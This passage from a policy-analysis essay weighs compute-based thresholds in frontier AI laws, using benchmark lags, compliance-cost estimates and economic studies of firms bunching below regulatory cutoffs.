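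The acceleration might also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen data is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the acceleration. The record is strong evidence that training compute alone was a poor guide to OpenAI's progress up to 2025, but weak evidence about 2026.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to wait to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. A perplexity threshold would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations can't, but it would treat GPT-4o and o3 the same. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that perplexity ignores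 reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that scores are also hard to compare between companies because companies divide text into tokens differently.

### How far open models trail, and who gains from better methods

If developers who follow the leaders need less compute, how long they take to catch up matters more than the size of their training runs. For V4 Pro and GPT-5, that delay was about nine months. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important benchmarks. Fortune's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), from the same month, also describes Chinese models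 as competitive on capability and far cheaper to use.

Benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because companies publish their most favorable scores and saturated tests hide the leader's advantage. Most of this evidence fits a lag of about six to twelve months, though the lag is shorter on common benchmarks and possibly longer on difficult work.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that the richest developers use the same advances. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient for everyone, a developer with 10^25 operations gets what used to take 10^26, and one with 10^27 gets what used to take 10^28. The richer developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute, and its models should still be better.

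The advantage of developers with more compute may even grow. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports experiments on algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023, in which efficiency improvements had larger effects as models used more compute. If a method gives a fivefold gain on a small run and a twentyfold gain on a large one, its discovery widens the gap between the two developers. The experiments cover only algorithms from before reasoning models became common, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same pattern.

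The current ranking suggests that a high compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find the most capable models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. The model's developer spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. V4 Pro scored 149.7 several months earlier.

A threshold that picks out the leading models is worse at finding dangerous ones, because a model can do harm without being among the most capable. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. More capable models don't protect Firefox's more than 200 million users, although an early warning about what the leading models can do would give software makers time to repair the flaws.

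### Measurements that would settle the matter

OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their models' predictions improved, and a regulator could ask them how many operations they used to train each model. If larger training runs explain most of the improvement since February 2026, compute still tracks pretraining progress well. If they explain little of it, efficiency gains are large enough that lawmakers would need to replace the compute measure as well as change the number. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to keep both options open.

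A second measurement would directly track how much compute dangerous abilities require over time. For each ability, evaluators could record the compute used by the first model that succeeds, then the least compute used by any model that succeeds six, twelve and twenty-four months later. The count should include post-training, and every model should get the same amount of compute for answering. Suppose the first success takes 3 × 10^26 operations. If every successful model two years later still needs more than 10^26, the American threshold would still cover models with that ability. If one succeeds with less than 10^25 within a year, it would fall below both the American and European thresholds, and regulators would need capability tests or designation to cover such models.

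It is easier to find out whether the rules miss wealthy developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers. Equivalent figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, along with their revenue and research budgets, would fill in every unknown cell in the table of developers. If one of them spends more than $1 billion a year on research but has revenue below $500 million, the revenue test in the American state laws misses a developer that could easily afford the heavier duties.

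## What being covered costs, and who can bear it

How much over-inclusion hurts a developer depends on what it costs to comply, and much of that cost is fixed. A company has to read the law, write a safety framework and set up a way to report incidents whether it has thirty employees or three thousand. The burden is therefore:

burden = compliance cost ÷ development budget

The table applies this to two illustrative bills. At the $2 per chip-hour used in the earlier example, the second and third budgets would pay for training runs at the European and American thresholds.

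| Training budget | Operations it buys | Burden of a $1 million bill | Burden of a $5 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 × 10^23 | 100% | 500% |
| $14 million | 10^25 | 7% | 36% |
| $140 million | 10^26 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| $1 billion | 7 × 10^26 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

These percentages overstate the burden because developers also pay for experiments. If a developer's research computing costs four to ten times as much as its final runs, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the burden falls to between a quarter and a tenth of the figure shown. A company that releases six models a year can also spread the cost of one safety framework over all of them, which a startup with a single model can't do.

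### Two predictions about fixed costs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model, and that organisations with more resources are probably better able to handle regulation. Belfield gives no figure for compliance, but expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and the compute threshold to rise with them. If so, every covered developer would be in the bottom row of the table or below it.

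But the duties Belfield has in mind would also grow, and might come to include government approval before training, which could cost far more than paperwork. A developer that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays $4.8 million a day, so a week's wait for approval would cost about $34 million if the chips sat idle. None of the three American state laws requires such approval.

Appenzeller and Perault predict that compliance will divert startups' money from building products and leave the market more concentrated, but they don't estimate the cost of compliance. Sacks made a similar complaint about the federal draft that circulated in October 2026.

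The two predictions are mostly about different developers. A $1 million bill would hardly matter to a company that spends $140 million on a training run, but it would be ruinous for one that spends $1 million. Even among developers with large budgets, a law may favour the established ones. They already test their models and publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little to their costs, while a newcomer has to set all of this up.

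### Estimates of the bill

The most detailed estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced Article 28b, a draft from the European Parliament that differs from the final Act. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for these models, added up three costs:

- **Internal tests.** Five extra staff work for three months at San Francisco salaries on a model of 10^24 operations. The time rises by a third with each tenfold increase in compute.
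- **Outside tests.** Experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, and the developer also pays support staff and a flat fee of €30,000. Larger models are more likely to fail and need a second round.
- **Paperwork.** Documentation and a quality management system cost €360,000, a figure based on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Total with paperwork | Share of investment (The Future Society) | Share of one run's rental cost in 2026 |
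|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 4% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, but its investment figures include the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. The last column compares the same costs with the mid-range price of renting chips for a single run, using the same exchange rate. At the EU's threshold for systemic risk, this makes the costs about ten times as high as a share of the developer's spending. Adding the cost of experiments to the developer's budget lowers that share to between 0.4 and 1 percent.

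The estimate leaves out incident reporting and protection against theft, both of which the final Act requires for models with systemic risk. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the EU's code of practice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025), but that complaint can't be checked against a developer's budget.

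The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. In August 2025 the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle reports and enforce the bill, which then still included outside audits. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also gives no figure for developers' costs.

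A company that only just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development. If the Act's duties start to matter when they cost 1 percent of that spending, they would have to cost the company $3.3 million a year. For a company that only just qualifies for the top tier, they would have to cost $33 million a year.

Outside audits, which Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would require, are the hardest duty to price because the service is neither standardised nor widely sold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks exist. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says there is no healthy market in organisations that could verify developers' safety practices.

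#### Counting hours

In September 2024, the US government proposed a reporting rule under President Biden's since-revoked order and estimated how much time compliance would take. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, or owned very large computing clusters, would have notified the Commerce Department every quarter and answered its questions about security and test results. The Federal Register (2024) gives a total of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced.

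Rinehart (2025) points out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department's estimate comes to 333 hours each for 15 companies. For five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. At $150 an hour, roughly the rate Rinehart cites for cybersecurity consultants, 333 hours would cost about $50,000. Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. The head of a crypto payments company suggested a figure of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

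Official estimates of this kind are often inaccurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also used language models to estimate how much work complying with the RAISE Act would take. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) gives their estimates for the June 2025 version, which was stricter than the final law: 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, and these may not include auditors' fees or the computing used for tests. But even the highest estimate comes to about $420,000 at $150 an hour, less than half a percent of the $100 million a model had to cost to be covered under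 the draft's main test. These figures support Belfield's claim, although Rinehart opposes the bill.

### What firms do at other cutoffs

If duties are expensive, some firms will try to stay just below the cutoff. Economists call this bunching and use it to estimate what a rule costs.

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report details of every employee to the labour ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. It found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, and far fewer firms just above it. Without such a rule, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases.

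Garicano and colleagues use the shape of that bulge and the smaller number of large firms to estimate that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages without being subject to the rules. These percentages don't apply to AI developers, because most of the cost in France rises with the number of workers, whereas much of the cost of an AI law is fixed.

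American securities law sets some thresholds by a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, examined companies' filings from 1994 to 2018 and found that companies bunched below three thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in years when those thresholds were in force. Companies stayed below mostly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. The study estimates that the rules cost the median company 4.1 percent of its market value in total, and finds that the fixed part of the cost weighs more on small companies.

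Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, is more sceptical about the $75 million cutoff, above which an outside auditor must check a company's financial controls. Between 2003 and 2015, the expected number of filings just below the cutoff was 1,121, and the actual number was 151 higher. Nearly all the excess came before 2010.

The two studies differ mainly in how much they infer from bunching. Ewens and colleagues convert it into dollars using an outside estimate of what it costs a company to take on too much debt. Dharmapala warns that researchers can't directly observe the cost of keeping the float down, so a lack of bunching could mean either that complying with the rules is cheap or that avoiding them is expensive.

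Bunching also doesn't show that a rule has changed an industry much. Ewens and colleagues calculate that all the costs they estimated together explain only 7.4 percent of the fall in the rate at which venture-backed firms go public.

### Whether developers would stop just short of a compute threshold

Dean Ball pointed out in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay that companies generally want to grow, so a size cutoff works against their goals. A compute threshold instead gives them another reason to reduce an expense they would already like to cut.

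A simple model shows how far a developer might go. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same value to a model, and the developer has planned a run at which one more dollar of compute would bring in exactly one dollar. Cutting the run by a fraction x then costs the developer roughly:

loss ≈ ½ × x² × cost of the run

A developer that shrinks a training run to stay below a threshold loses little at first, because the last operations were worth barely more than they cost. For a run of about $260 million, cutting 9 percent of the operations loses about $1 million, and cutting nearly a fifth loses about $5 million. If being covered cost $1 million, a developer planning up to about 1.1 × 10^26 operations would do better to stay below the American threshold of 10^26. At $5 million, that would be true up to about 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that wanted 5 × 10^26 would comply.

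Some bunching is therefore likely, but it would be nearly impossible to detect. If 30 models a year were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^26 and 10^27, only one to three would be close enough to the threshold for their developers to cut back. By comparison, Dharmapala had more than a thousand filings to work with. Even a model just below a threshold, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro seems to be, would not prove that its developer was avoiding the law.

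Developers could also lower the measured quantity without giving up much, as American companies did with debt. They might train on a stronger model's answers, or use less compute in training and more when the model answers. Regulators concerned about dangerous abilities should worry more about these methods than about developers that cut a training run by 9 percent, because the resulting models could be just as capable as models trained with more compute.

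### Companies that modify or publish models

Companies that never attempt a large training run may still have duties if they modify a large model. The American state laws leave some doubt about when those duties apply, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are clearer. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training took. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead.

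For a model trained with 10^25 operations, reaching the one-third limit would cost about $8.7 million at the mid-range 2026 price, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it would cost about $33 million. Oddly, a company that spent $10 million modifying the smaller model would take on the full duties, while one that spent $25 million modifying Llama would not. For a model of only 10^23 operations, reaching the limit would cost about $87,000, which many startups could exceed. They would have only the EU's lighter duties and would have to document only their own changes.

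In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the proposed federal reporting rule partly because open-source projects don't fit traditional models of ownership. If volunteers from several institutions train a model together, it may be unclear who must file the report.

At 10^26 operations this is mostly a future problem, since few volunteers could raise $260 million. It could matter sooner at lower thresholds. The EU excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. New York exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but California's law has no such exemption.

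### Relief for small firms, and duties that rise in steps

The EU's relief for small developers makes compliance easier without removing the duties. The AI Act's explanatory text calls for simplified ways to comply that don't cost small firms too much, and the code of practice lets small and mid-sized developers ask the Commission's AI Office for support. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can also show compliance by a method other than the code. A startup that designs its own method, though, may pay more in legal fees than it saves.

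The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time. The think tank interface contrasts this with the roughly 33 models that already exceeded the compute threshold in 2025, but the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, which is within the expected range.

Duties that rise in steps do more to soften a cutoff. If the lighter duties in the American state laws cost $100,000, the developer in the simple model above would cut its training run by no more than about 3 percent to avoid them. The expensive duties depend on revenue, which companies want to increase. Ball's reasoning supports this arrangement, because only the cheaper duties depend on compute alone, which companies like to reduce.

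Even when duties increase in several small steps, some companies may stay below each threshold to avoid them, since American companies bunched below all three float cutoffs. Delaying the heavier duties helps with companies that cross a threshold only briefly. Under the securities rules introduced in 1992, a small company kept its lighter duties until its float or revenue had exceeded $25 million for two years in a row.

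Fines can also rise with a model's compute cost. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a $260 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $26 million and $78 million. SB 53 instead caps fines at $1 million per violation, which protects smaller developers from ruin but gives the richest ones little financial reason to comply.

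Governments could also take over part of the fixed cost. Under ARI's blueprint, government staff would at first carry out all examinations of the covered developers, which are those that pass 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. If a market for private verifiers emerged, each developer might eventually need two verifiers for each of five areas of risk. A company that had just crossed the threshold would then need as many examinations as the largest one, so small developers would find the early phase easier.

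### Finding out the real cost

Developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, so they now know what it costs them. California's Department of Technology could ask each developer how many hours its staff spent, what it paid lawyers and outside evaluators, and how much computing its tests used. The answers should leave out work the developer would have done anyway and list the costs of the lighter duties separately. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later laws, and it could also provide evidence about costs.

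The results would matter most for thresholds near 10^25 operations. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, it adds less than 1 percent to the $26 million cost of a training run at that level, and Belfield is right even there. If it costs $5 million, it adds 19 percent, and legislators would have good reason to exempt companies with small budgets. At 10^26 operations, $5 million adds only about 2 percent.

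Illinois could record the fees charged for its first audits in 2028, which would give Congress actual prices to use instead of guesses. To detect whether developers are bunching just below a threshold, a regulator would also need to know about training runs that stop short of it. The EU's notices don't cover those runs, but a one-line report from any developer that passes half the threshold would.
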